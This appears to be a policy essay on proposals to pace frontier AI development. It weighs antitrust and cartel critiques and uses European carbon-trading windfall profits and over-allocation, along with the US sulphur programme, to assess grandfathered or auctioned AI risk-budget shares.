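The competition critics start from the companies' own behaviour. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The law firm Holland & Knight describes Amodei's plan in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and development limits, which could cover the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI. Cooperation with other governments, including China's, would come last. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day.

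Smaller companies saw an industry-wide freeze as a threat. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) cites David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that whoever had the strongest model during a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a private slowdown would lock in the few labs with the most "compute, capital, and distribution". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned that smaller firms might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

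Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in Washington Monthly on 7 October, and suggested how to structure safety talks without an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

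The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October, argues that a joint slowdown would let the leading AI companies act as a cartel. These companies lose money because each must keep spending to avoid falling behind. If they all slow down together, each can cut spending without fear that a rival will overtake it. Expensive safety rules also keep out new companies, and a deal with China would restrain the cheap open models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article compares the AI companies to American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that no member of a price agreement could secretly undercut the others. It argues that outside evaluators who check every company's commitments would serve the same purpose.

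It is hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel by its parts, because both need a limit, a way to check that members respect it and a penalty for those who don't. But the article shows only that the leading companies might profit from a slowdown. It does not address how likely a catastrophe is, and a rule that profits its supporters can still be necessary.

### What competitors may not agree among themselves

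American law is strict about such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms, but condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering the justification. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions as *per se* violations.

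Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He tests this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still limits another's output. A formal pact between the labs carries the most legal risk, because the terms that make it work, such as verification and penalties for defectors, also prove that an agreement exists.

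Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition led to dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question with triple damages at stake.

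Not all lawyers think the companies need a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. A March article in *Lawfare* proposed a legal safe harbour for safety collaboration, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI that would hold back improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's comment about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Felstead, the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and several executives publicly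 endorsing the same essay may not amount to one.

If Developers X, Y and Z privately agreed to hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a risk budget, they would be limiting output and dividing the market, which are two of the forbidden categories. If Congress passed a law giving them the same shares, the antitrust problem would largely disappear because, as Felstead explains, obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. But a newcomer would face the same division either way. Cartels also tend to set quotas by past sales because existing members find that division easiest to accept, which is the same reason legislatures grandfather.

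### The advocates' replies, and what changed after October

Whether pacing locks in today's leaders depends on the kind of rule. Under the AI Futures Project's approach, the limits apply only to systems above a specified capability level. A company six months behind could keep working until it reached that level while the leaders waited. If the leaders waited three months, the gap would shrink to about three months. In the freeze that Bellamy fears, everybody stops and the gap stays at six months. Grandfathered risk shares would be closer to the freeze, because the smaller company would get a small share based on its limited past activity and would have to buy more to catch up.

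Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, relies more on legislation than on coordination between companies. This answers much of the legal objection, though not Karpf's question of who should write the rules. Besides thresholds, it proposes a period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but still finds Anthropic's safety standards inadequate.

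Amodei also offered evidence that a leader loses something by slowing down. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He calls this delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, replies that no outsider can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, about a delay of more than a month. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. One company's delay can't settle the cartel question, because the critics object to what happens when all the leaders slow down together.

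Another reply doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Many people who want AI development to slow down have no AI company to protect and want stricter limits than the companies do. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international deal. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. But UA.News also reports that the draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October only through a leak, and that one of the company's lobbyists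 then promised to revise it.

### Could an auction satisfy the competition critics?

Auctioning the shares would answer part of the cartel charge. Suppose a cap spared the leading developers an expensive race and so raised their combined profits by $5 billion a year. If they received their shares free, they would keep that money and have good reason to lobby for a cap. In a competitive auction, much of it would go to the government, and a developer that still asked for a cap would be easier to believe. With only three serious bidders, though, the auction might not be competitive, because each might learn to bid low.

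An auction would not help Cohere much, though. Frosst complains that a few labs have the most capital, and his company would have to outbid them. Supporters of auctions can accept that result as long as total risk stays under the cap and the winners pay. The competition critics would see it as another way to keep the same companies ahead. The two groups also disagree about inspection. Christoph's multipliers require evaluators with extensive access to each company's work, while The American Conservative views that access as a cartel's way to discipline its members.

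The open competition that these critics prefer would leave total risk without a limit. That is easier to accept for someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, and much of the disagreement is probably about how likely catastrophe is. The rest is about whether a legislature can set a cap that the leading companies haven't written. The Acid Rain Program is somewhat encouraging, since lobbyists there won allowances from one another but hardly changed the total. Grandfathered risk shares would suit neither group, because today's leaders would pay nothing and the law would give them a division of the market that they could not legally agree on among themselves.

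## Who keeps the money when shares are free

European governments gave power companies free carbon allowances partly to protect their profits. The companies charged customers for the allowances anyway, and their profits went up.

### Why a free allowance raises the price

Suppose a gas plant burns €40 of fuel to generate one megawatt-hour of electricity and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Before carbon trading, its owner runs it whenever the electricity price is at least €40. Once trading begins and an allowance for one tonne sells for €20, each megawatt-hour also uses up €8 of allowances. If the owner sells electricity at €45, it earns €5 more than it spends on fuel but gives up the €8 it could have made by selling the allowances, which economists call an opportunity cost. So the owner runs the plant only when the price is at least €48. This is true even if it got the allowances for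 free, because it could still sell them for €20 each.

In a competitive electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone. If that is the gas plant, every generator gets €8 more per megawatt-hour, whatever its own emissions. The table shows what three kinds of plant gain or lose per megawatt-hour.

| Plant | Emissions (tonnes) | Value of allowances used | Result with 90% of allowances free | Result with none free |
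|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.4 | €8 | +€7.20 | 0 |
| Coal | 0.9 | €18 | +€6.20 | −€10 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | +€8 | +€8 |

The coal plant collects the extra €8 and spends €1.80 on the tenth of its allowances that it has to buy, which leaves €6.20. If it had to buy them all, it would spend €18 and lose €10. It would break even with free allowances for 56% of its emissions, so any free allowances above that are a windfall.

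The nuclear plant gains €8 without receiving any allowances. An auction would take away the gas plant's windfall and turn the coal plant's into a loss, but the nuclear plant would keep its gain, which comes from the cap itself. That gain is harder to object to because it gives investors a reason to build plants that don't emit.

The gain depends on which plant sets the price. If a coal plant did, the price would rise by €18, and the nuclear plant would gain that amount.

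This assumes a frozen baseline. If the gas plant received another 0.4 allowances for every extra megawatt-hour, the allowance price would cancel out, as it would under Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, and the owner would go back to selling at €40. A frozen baseline therefore stops a firm from enlarging its share, but it also makes the firm charge customers for the share it has. *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) gives the prospect of a larger share as one reason generators might not add the full allowance price, since some expected their current output to earn them a bigger allocation later. Another reason was that they feared governments would step in if profits looked excessive.

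### What European electricity customers paid

From 2005 to 2007, the first years of the EU scheme, governments issued more than 2.2 billion allowances a year and gave almost all of them away, about 60% to the power sector. Sijm and his co-authors used two methods to measure how much of the allowance price was passed on to electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands.

They first took the 2005 price of electricity for delivery in 2006, subtracted the cost of fuel, and tested how closely the remainder followed the carbon costs of the plant they assumed was setting the price. The estimated pass-through was 117% in peak hours and 60% off-peak in Germany, and 78% and 80% in the Netherlands. The German peak figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumed that coal plants set the price, but gas plants sometimes set it in peak hours and gas prices rose that year. The result also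 depends on the months chosen. For January to July 2005 alone, Dutch peak pass-through was 38%. Traders may have taken a while to get used to the carbon price, but rising gas prices or a shortage of generating capacity could also explain the difference.

They then corrected for the cost of coal and compared German prices in each hour with those in the same hour of 2004, before carbon trading began. They concentrated on three to four in the afternoon, when other influences were weakest, and concluded that companies had passed on the full allowance price. Companies paused this in September 2005, when a public argument in Germany about charging for free allowances seems to have made them cautious. Managers eventually said openly that they were maximising profit, and traders went back to including the full carbon price.

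Sijm and colleagues estimated how carbon prices affect profits by simulating the power markets of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands with carbon at €20 a tonne. When they assumed perfect competition and customers who didn't cut their use, power companies' yearly profits almost doubled, from €13.9 billion to €27.5 billion. Free allowances accounted for €7.7 billion of the increase. The other €5.9 billion came from higher prices, and the companies would have earned it even if they had bought every allowance. When the researchers assumed that large producers already held back output to raise prices, and that customers did cut their use, profits rose by only €4.8 billion, and without the free allowances they would have fallen slightly. The researchers say these figures show only the order of magnitude.

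In the simulations, results varied widely between companies. E.ON and EdF, which had a lot of nuclear power, gained even without free allowances. STEAG, which ran only coal plants, and Vattenfall Europe, which burned a lot of brown coal, lost money without free allowances and made money with them.

For the Netherlands, the researchers estimated a windfall of €300–600 million a year, about half the value of the allowances that Dutch power companies received. An earlier consultancy estimate for 2005 was €19 million for the four largest companies. It assumed they had sold 90% of that year's electricity in 2003 and 2004, when carbon prices were low. Both estimates could be roughly right, since a company can't raise prices on electricity it has already sold, and the windfall grows as old contracts run out.

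The British figures are the most useful for judging how much compensation companies need. In a report to the UK government, consultants estimated that the power sector gained £800 million a year, although it received free allowances for only 134 million of the 157 million tonnes it emitted. In their model, the sector would have broken even with free allowances for 45 million tonnes, or 29% of its emissions, though individual companies would still have gained or lost.

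In a 2014 study of the Spanish electricity market, Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant found that companies passed on nearly all of their emissions costs. According to *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university, UC3M in Madrid, the regulation cost the companies nothing and gave them a windfall equal to 80% of their emissions costs. This means that for each euro of allowances a company used, customers paid about 80 cents, which the company could keep if it had received the allowances for free. The 80% figure is for the companies as a group. As in the example above, a nuclear plant with no emissions costs would gain too.

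### What the stock market thought

These studies depend on estimating what electricity would have cost without a carbon price. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur 2011) avoids this problem by using share prices. On 25 April 2006 the first figures on countries' actual emissions leaked, and the price of an allowance fell from €28 to €14 within three days. The published version (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur 2013) estimates that a single year's allowances lost €28 billion in value. If the carbon price had been a burden on heavy emitters, their shares should have risen when it fell.

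After correcting for movements in the whole market, the share prices of electricity and gas companies fell 1.7% in three days, and those of basic metals producers fell 3.1%. The average fall for all 552 companies was 0.5%. Among power companies, those with low emissions generally lost most. Fortum fell 8.8%, the nuclear company British Energy 7.1% and EdF 5.0%, while Drax, which burned coal, fell 1.9%. Network operators such as National Grid, which neither generated nor sold electricity, hardly moved. There were exceptions, as coal-heavy RWE fell 4.5% and Iberdrola, with fairly low emissions, rose 1.5%. But the general pattern fits the example of the nuclear plant in the table. When carbon gets cheaper, electricity prices fall too, and a company with no carbon costs bears the full loss, while a coal company also saves on allowances.

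Outside the power sector, most industries had received more allowances than they needed, and the companies with the largest free allocations lost the most market value, about €27 for each tonne of yearly allowances.

Because the market was new, Bushnell and colleagues think it would be "heroic" to assume that investors had processed the news completely and accurately. They also couldn't detect the effect of each company's surplus or shortage of allowances, perhaps because they knew only how many each had received, not how many it had since bought or sold. When they widened the window to thirty days, the effects were in the same direction but much less precisely estimated. Still, their method requires no assumption about which plant sets the price, and their results broadly agree with those of studies that make one.

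### Heavy industry, and who commissioned the studies

Steel, cement and chemical companies got free allowances for a different reason. They compete with producers outside the EU, and governments feared that having to pay for carbon would drive their production abroad. The argument assumes that they can't raise their prices much. If they can, they make the same kind of windfall as the power companies, and customers have the same reason to buy imports as they would under an auction.

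*Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS?*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, tests whether European producers passed the price of allowances on to customers. It compares European prices with American ones, since American producers paid no carbon price, and finds that European prices rose relative to American ones when allowances became more expensive. Pass-through was 100% or more for petrol, diesel and gasoil, close to 100% for two kinds of steel and two common plastics, and 33% for polystyrene. Refineries reacted within two weeks and steelmakers after about a month. If pass-through was complete for everything that refineries and steelmakers sold, their windfall from 2005 to 2008 was €14 billion.

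Industry objected that the study had left out important influences such as the price of crude oil. De Bruyn, Markowska and Nelissen (2010) replied in *Will the energy-intensive industry profit from EU ETS under Phase 3?*, a CE Delft report commissioned by the European Climate Foundation, that carbon and raw material prices had hardly moved together between April 2005 and September 2009. That reasonably answers the objection about raw materials, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the two continents, such as changes in local demand. Pass-through above 100% is possible in theory, but it could also mean that the estimate for refineries included effects other than that of the carbon price.

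It is harder to explain why companies with spare allowances would raise their prices at all. The cap was loose for most industrial companies until at least 2010, so meeting it cost them nothing. The report concedes that theory alone can't settle whether they passed on the value of free allowances. A manager who looks only at the company's bills has no reason to raise prices, but one who considers what the allowances could be sold for does. The report argues that the market pushes companies to consider the sale value.

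The largest estimates come from a later CE Delft study, *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021), which covers fifteen industrial sectors and aviation in nineteen countries. In its summary, CE Delft estimates the extra profit at between €30 billion and just over €50 billion. CE Delft did the study for Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns to end free allowances and used the top of the range, "up to 50 billion euros", in *The Phantom Leakage* (2021).

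Most of the total in that briefing is pass-through, an estimated €26–46 billion that customers paid in higher prices. That is more than 80% of the total even at the low end. Surplus allowances brought in €1.6 billion over the period, and swapping cheap foreign carbon credits for European allowances brought in another €3 billion. Refineries were short of allowances and spent €1.8 billion on extra ones, but at the top of the pass-through range they still come out €11.3 billion ahead.

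Someone who doubts the price studies could therefore accept the first two figures and reject most of the total. The sponsor probably explains why the public heard the higher number, though it does not make the calculation wrong. The European Commission, which had designed the scheme, had less reason to want a large estimate. It commissioned its own research from the Oeko-Institut in Germany and CE Delft. According to the resulting study, *Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through in the EU ETS*, cement, steel, fertiliser and refinery companies were passing carbon costs on to customers. CE Delft worked on all of these studies, so they are not fully independent of one another.

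The evidence is strong for electricity and weaker for heavy industry, where the amounts are also much less certain. In 2013 the EU began making most power companies buy their allowances, while industry still got most of its allowances free.

### Why American utilities gained less

The Acid Rain Program also gave away nearly all its allowances, but it probably didn't produce windfalls like the European ones. In the 1990s state regulators set most American utilities' prices based on their costs, so these utilities couldn't charge customers for the market value of allowances they had received for free. If a utility sold a spare allowance, the regulator could make it use the money to lower prices.

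A utility given 50,000 free allowances a year would hold $10 million worth at the $200 a ton that Congress expected. In a competitive market, it would have reason to recover that full amount from its customers, but a regulator who counted only money spent would let it recover nothing for the allowances.

Regulation changed who received the benefit of free allowances. From 2000 the cleanest units received about 500,000 more allowances a year than they needed to cover their past emissions, a surplus worth about $100 million a year at $200 each. Where regulators passed that money on, electricity customers in the states favored by the formula gained at the expense of customers elsewhere.

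Sulphur allowances also cost less than carbon allowances per unit of electricity. A coal plant that burns 10 million Btu of fuel per megawatt-hour and emits 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu would emit 12 pounds, or 0.006 short tons, per megawatt-hour. It would use $1.20 of allowances, compared with €18 for the European coal plant in the table. Even without price regulation, the American windfall per megawatt-hour would have been much smaller.

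Some states later let the market set electricity prices, and companies there could charge for free allowances as European ones did. But the American record from most of the programme's early years mainly shows that a government can give allowances away without a large windfall if it also controls prices. No regulator sets AI companies' prices, so the European record is the better guide to what grandfathered risk shares would do.

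### What scarce AI would be worth

If a catastrophic risk budget limited how much frontier AI developers could offer, the price would probably rise, and holders of free shares would keep the difference. The following invented figures show how that would work.

Suppose developers rent out frontier AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, by the hour. Each hour costs developers $2 to supply, and competition keeps the price at $2. Customers buy 1 billion hours a year at that price, and each 10-cent increase reduces this by 50 million hours. Assessors estimate that each billion hours carries a catastrophic risk of 0.125%, so an annual risk budget of 0.1% allows 800 million hours.

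With 200 million fewer hours available, the price rises to $2.40, at which customers want exactly 800 million hours. The right to supply one hour is now worth 40 cents. A developer that got the right for free still charges customers for it, because it could sell the right to a rival instead. Together the developers gain $320 million a year. Developer X, with 40% of the shares, gets $128 million, Y gets $112 million and Z gets $80 million. In a competitive auction, customers would pay the same $2.40, but the $320 million would go to the government.

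Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Price per hour | Hours sold | Developers' gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.40 | 800 million | $320 million |
| The budget allows 1.2 billion hours | $2.00 | 1 billion | none |
| Rivals outside the cap offer equally useful AI at $2.10 | $2.10 | 950 million, 150 million of them outside the cap | $80 million |
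| One company controls the market and already limits sales | $3.00 | 500 million | none |

A cap that allows more than developers would sell anyway creates no scarcity and no windfall, just as the EU's surplus of allowances pushed their price almost to zero in 2007.

Outside rivals matter most when customers see them as good substitutes. These might be foreign companies or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the study of European share prices, the companies that lost most when the carbon price fell were those in carbon-heavy industries that sold mainly within the EU, where most of their competitors paid the carbon price too. By the same logic, American developers would gain more from a risk cap if it also covered Chinese developers and open models. A rival six months behind the frontier might be good enough for routine office work but not for difficult research, so the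 developers could raise prices only for the research. If the rival kept improving while the cap held the leaders back, the windfall would shrink.

The rival that keeps prices down also weakens the cap. In the third row, customers buy 950 million hours instead of 800 million. If the extra hours are as dangerous as the others, total risk is about 0.12% instead of 0.1%. European heavy industry faced the same trade-off. Competition from outside the EU would limit windfalls by moving sales and emissions to places without a carbon price. A large windfall would suggest that the cap was working and that the government had given away something valuable.

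The last row shows that a cap isn't the only possible source of high prices. A single seller would choose to supply 500 million hours, well below the limit, at $3. But a cap could still help a few large developers that currently compete hard. Bushnell and colleagues mention that an environmental rule can become a focal point for collusion, a number that rivals can all settle on without negotiating. A published division of a risk budget could easily become such a focal point.

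A very safe developer would be like the nuclear plant. If its agents carried almost no catastrophic risk, it would use almost no shares and still get $2.40 an hour. That would reward safety whether the other developers bought their shares or got them for free. But as in an auction, a developer whose risk the assessors underestimated would get the same money.

### Shares for models instead of hours

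The example treats each hour of use as adding to the risk, as each megawatt-hour adds carbon. A regulator might instead require a share only when a developer trains or releases a new model. Serving another customer would then use up none of the share, so the developer would have no reason to add the share's value to its hourly price. The rule would raise prices only if it reduced the number of developers able to offer a top model or delayed the best models. The effect could be small with three strong competitors, and large if only one of them had enough shares to train the next model. The electricity studies are of little help in estimating its size.

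Training costs raise another problem, which power companies also face but may be worse for AI developers. Suppose that in the example $1.50 of the $2 price covers running the model and 50 cents goes towards the cost of training it. Before the cap, X sold 400 million hours and collected $200 million a year towards training. Under the cap, the right to supply an hour is worth 90 cents, the difference between the $2.40 price and the $1.50 running cost. Developers that had already paid for training would bid up to that amount in an auction, which could leave X with nothing towards its training costs. To be as well off as before, X would need free shares for 222 million hours, or 69% of its allotment, compared with 29% of emissions in the British power model.

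So the case for compensating today's leaders could be stronger than the European experience suggests, at least for models they trained before anyone announced a cap. But it wouldn't justify giving them all their shares for free. If X received its full allotment of 320 million hours for free, it would collect $288 million a year, $88 million more than before the government limited its risk.

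## Whether past activity can be measured well enough to set a real limit

A cap reduces risk only if it is lower than the risk developers would have created anyway. In the first phase of the EU scheme, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more allowances than companies needed, because they had to set the totals before anyone had measured most plants' emissions.

### How Europe set its first totals

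In those years, the EU-wide cap was the sum of the totals in approved national allocation plans. Each government's plan set a total for its country's power plants and factories and divided it among them. The European Commission could reject a plan that looked too generous. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, compared ten countries and concluded that missing data was perhaps the biggest problem for nearly all of them.

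Governments knew their national emissions fairly well because they could calculate them from fuel-use statistics. But the EU required an allocation for each installation, and the statistics weren't that detailed. Most governments also had no legal power to demand the figures, and their allocation plans were due in March 2004. So they asked the companies, which cooperated readily because a plant without data would get no allowances. Some governments had older figures for individual plants, which could differ by as much as 20% from what the companies submitted. Germany wanted to use 1990 as its baseline, but nobody could reconstruct each plant's emissions for that year. Most countries settled for an average of a few recent years. Only Denmark, which already ran its own carbon trading scheme, had no serious data problem.

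Companies had an obvious reason to resolve any doubt in favour of higher emissions. Officials restrained them by comparing their claims with other records, and so did competitors, who watched each other's claims because a larger share for one company left less for the rest.

Governments then added forecasts, usually sector by sector, because they didn't want to set caps far below what their industries were expected to emit in 2005–07. Groups of firms argued that their own growth would be unusual, and the UK went from 14 proposed sectors to 52. Buchner and colleagues think the forecasts did some good, because the emissions the sectors hoped for added up to more than any plausible national total. But forecasting requires guessing economic growth and the prices of coal and gas, and any error carries over into the cap.

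The European Commission made governments remove 290 million allowances from their plans, but the final totals were still only about 1% below projected needs (Grubb and Neuhoff 2006, *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*). That gap is much smaller than the likely error in the projections, which also tend to be too high.

### The week the price halved

Through 2005 most traders thought allowances were scarce. Gas was expensive, so generators burned more coal, which takes more allowances per unit of electricity. The price of an allowance rose to around €30. On 21 April 2006 a trade newsletter ran an editorial titled "CO2 price still too low".

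In late April 2006 the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported similar surpluses, and Spain's shortage was smaller than traders had expected. The price of an allowance fell 54% in a week, from €29.20 at the close on Monday 24 April to €13.35 on Friday (Ellerman and Buchner, *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, 2006). A European Commission spokeswoman said there had been "no crash", since the market had opened at €6 and nobody then had expected more than €10 (IEMA, *Crashing carbon prices puts EU climate policy to the test*, 2006).

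The Commission published the first verified emissions on 15 May. Its release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006), covers 21 countries, whose plants emitted 1,785 million tonnes in 2005 against an average yearly allocation of 1,829 million. Ellerman and Buchner, using fuller data for 23 countries, found a surplus of 81 million allowances, or 3.9%. The surplus rises to about 8% if it includes the allowances that governments were holding back for new plants and auctions. The UK's National Audit Office (2012) gives a cap of 6,542 million tonnes for all three years and emissions of 6,093 million, a gap of nearly 7%.

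The price stayed near €15 until late September 2006, then fell close to zero by mid-2007. It could fall that far because companies generally couldn't carry spare allowances into the second phase, which began in 2008, so unused allowances would soon be worthless. Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, conceded that the problem had been over-allocation, according to Energia.gr's *EU Carbon Market Easy on Emitters During 2006* (2007).

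### Too many allowances, or real cuts?

A surplus doesn't prove that governments issued too many allowances, because companies also have allowances left over if they cut their emissions, which was the scheme's purpose. Ellerman and Buchner therefore proposed a stricter definition of over-allocation: issuing more allowances than firms would have needed without the scheme. Nobody can observe that number, so they looked for indirect evidence.

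The first test compared plants within each country. If a government had simply given out too many allowances, nearly every plant should have had some to spare. If the total had been about right, some plants would have had too many and others too few. For a country with a surplus overall, the measure was its net surplus divided by the sum of the surpluses at all the plants that had one. For a country that was short overall, it was the net shortage divided by the sum of the shortages, with a minus sign.

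| Country | Allowances for 2005 (millions) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51% | 1.0 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +13% | 0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4% | 0.45 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6% | −0.31 |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18% | −0.72 |

In Lithuania, only three plants were short of allowances. In Germany, some plants had 46 million spare allowances while others were short by 25 million, which could easily happen under a reasonable total number of allowances. Ellerman and Buchner presumed over-allocation where the ratio was above about 0.6. Countries above that threshold received 29% of all allowances and had a surplus of about 100 million. Ellerman and Buchner acknowledge that the threshold is a judgement, and a country where every plant had worked hard to cut emissions would also have a ratio close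 to 1.

The surplus also varied by industry. Power and heat plants were 2.4% short, while iron, steel and coke plants had 20% of their allowances left over. Governments had meant to give industry all the allowances it needed and make the power companies cut emissions.

The estimate of the real cuts starts from the baseline figures that governments had collected for the allocation plans, about 2,078 million tonnes a year around 2002. By 2005 the EU economy had grown by nearly 6%, and its emissions per unit of output were falling more slowly than in the 1990s. On those trends the plants would have emitted about 2,150 million tonnes in 2005. They emitted 2,007 million, which suggests a cut of 144 million tonnes, or nearly 7%.

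But companies had supplied the 2,078 figure, and they gained from a high one. Ellerman and Buchner couldn't measure the bias, but they calculated that it would have to be 5% in western Europe and 12% in the east for the cut to disappear. They thought both figures unlikely, though they found more bias in the east plausible, because records there were poor and the economies were changing fast. They called a cut about half the size of the first estimate "not unreasonable" but said the choice was arbitrary. Their final range for the cut was 50 to 200 million tonnes. The crash didn't help to narrow it, because emissions below what traders expected could mean either that traders had overestimated what plants needed or that they had underestimated how much managers would cut.

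With a second year of data, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) put the surplus for 2005 and 2006 at about 3%. Statistical models haven't settled how much of the surplus came from over-allocation and how much from abatement. *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) estimated that governments over-allocated about 280 million allowances in the three years and that plants cut 247 million tonnes. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, put over-allocation at 376 million allowances and cuts at 107 million tonnes. It also estimated that some plants emitted 119 million tonnes more than they would have without the scheme, so on its figures the first phase slightly increased emissions overall. Part of the reason may be that companies hoped higher emissions would earn them a larger allocation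 later.

### A second surplus, with better data

For the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, the Commission had verified emissions data to work from, and it demanded cuts to 14 of the first 17 plans it ruled on. Ellerman and Joskow, who attribute the first surplus to a lack of accurate data, expected better data to help. But the data improved only gradually. Germany based its second plan on average emissions in 2000–2005, and in the summer of 2006 independent verifiers had checked only a small share of those figures, according to *Preparations for second trading period* (2006), a notice from DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority.

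A surplus built up anyway, for different reasons. The financial crisis brought a recession, which nobody could have predicted from even an accurate record of 2005 emissions. Factories produced less, and emissions under the scheme fell 3% in 2008. Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading* (2009) reports that 2008 was also the first year companies could hand in credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries instead of EU allowances. Each credit they used left an allowance spare.

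This time companies could keep their spare allowances for later phases, so the price didn't collapse to zero, but the surplus lasted for years. In 2015, with the price well below €10, the EU decided to create a Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are too many, it auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve, and if there are too few, it releases some. By the Commission's figures, the 2024 surplus was 1.15 billion allowances, which sent 276 million into the reserve over the following year. *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (Budín, 2026) puts the 2025 surplus at 1.02 billion. According to Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes* (2026), the rules in force in early 2026 cancelled whatever the reserve held above 400 million,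 but in April the Commission proposed keeping those allowances as a buffer.

A government could attach a similar reserve to a risk budget. But the emissions reserve works because the Commission can count what companies emitted and subtract that from the allowances they received. With risk shares, the number of unused shares would depend on estimates of each developer's risk.

### The American programme had good data and still got a surprise

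Congress started with better figures, the federal data for 1985, which utilities hadn't supplied when asking for allowances. Most plants then had to monitor their emissions continuously. Utilities paid a $2,000 fine for each ton they couldn't cover with allowances. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports nearly 100% compliance.

Congress didn't foresee how cheap low-sulphur coal would become. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana has low-sulphur coal that is cheap to mine, but most coal plants are far to the east. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates, and the average cost of moving this coal to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Plants began to burn it because it was cheap, so their sulphur emissions were already falling before the programme began in 1995. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute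 about a third of the cuts in the programme's early years to cheaper rail transport and two thirds to the programme.

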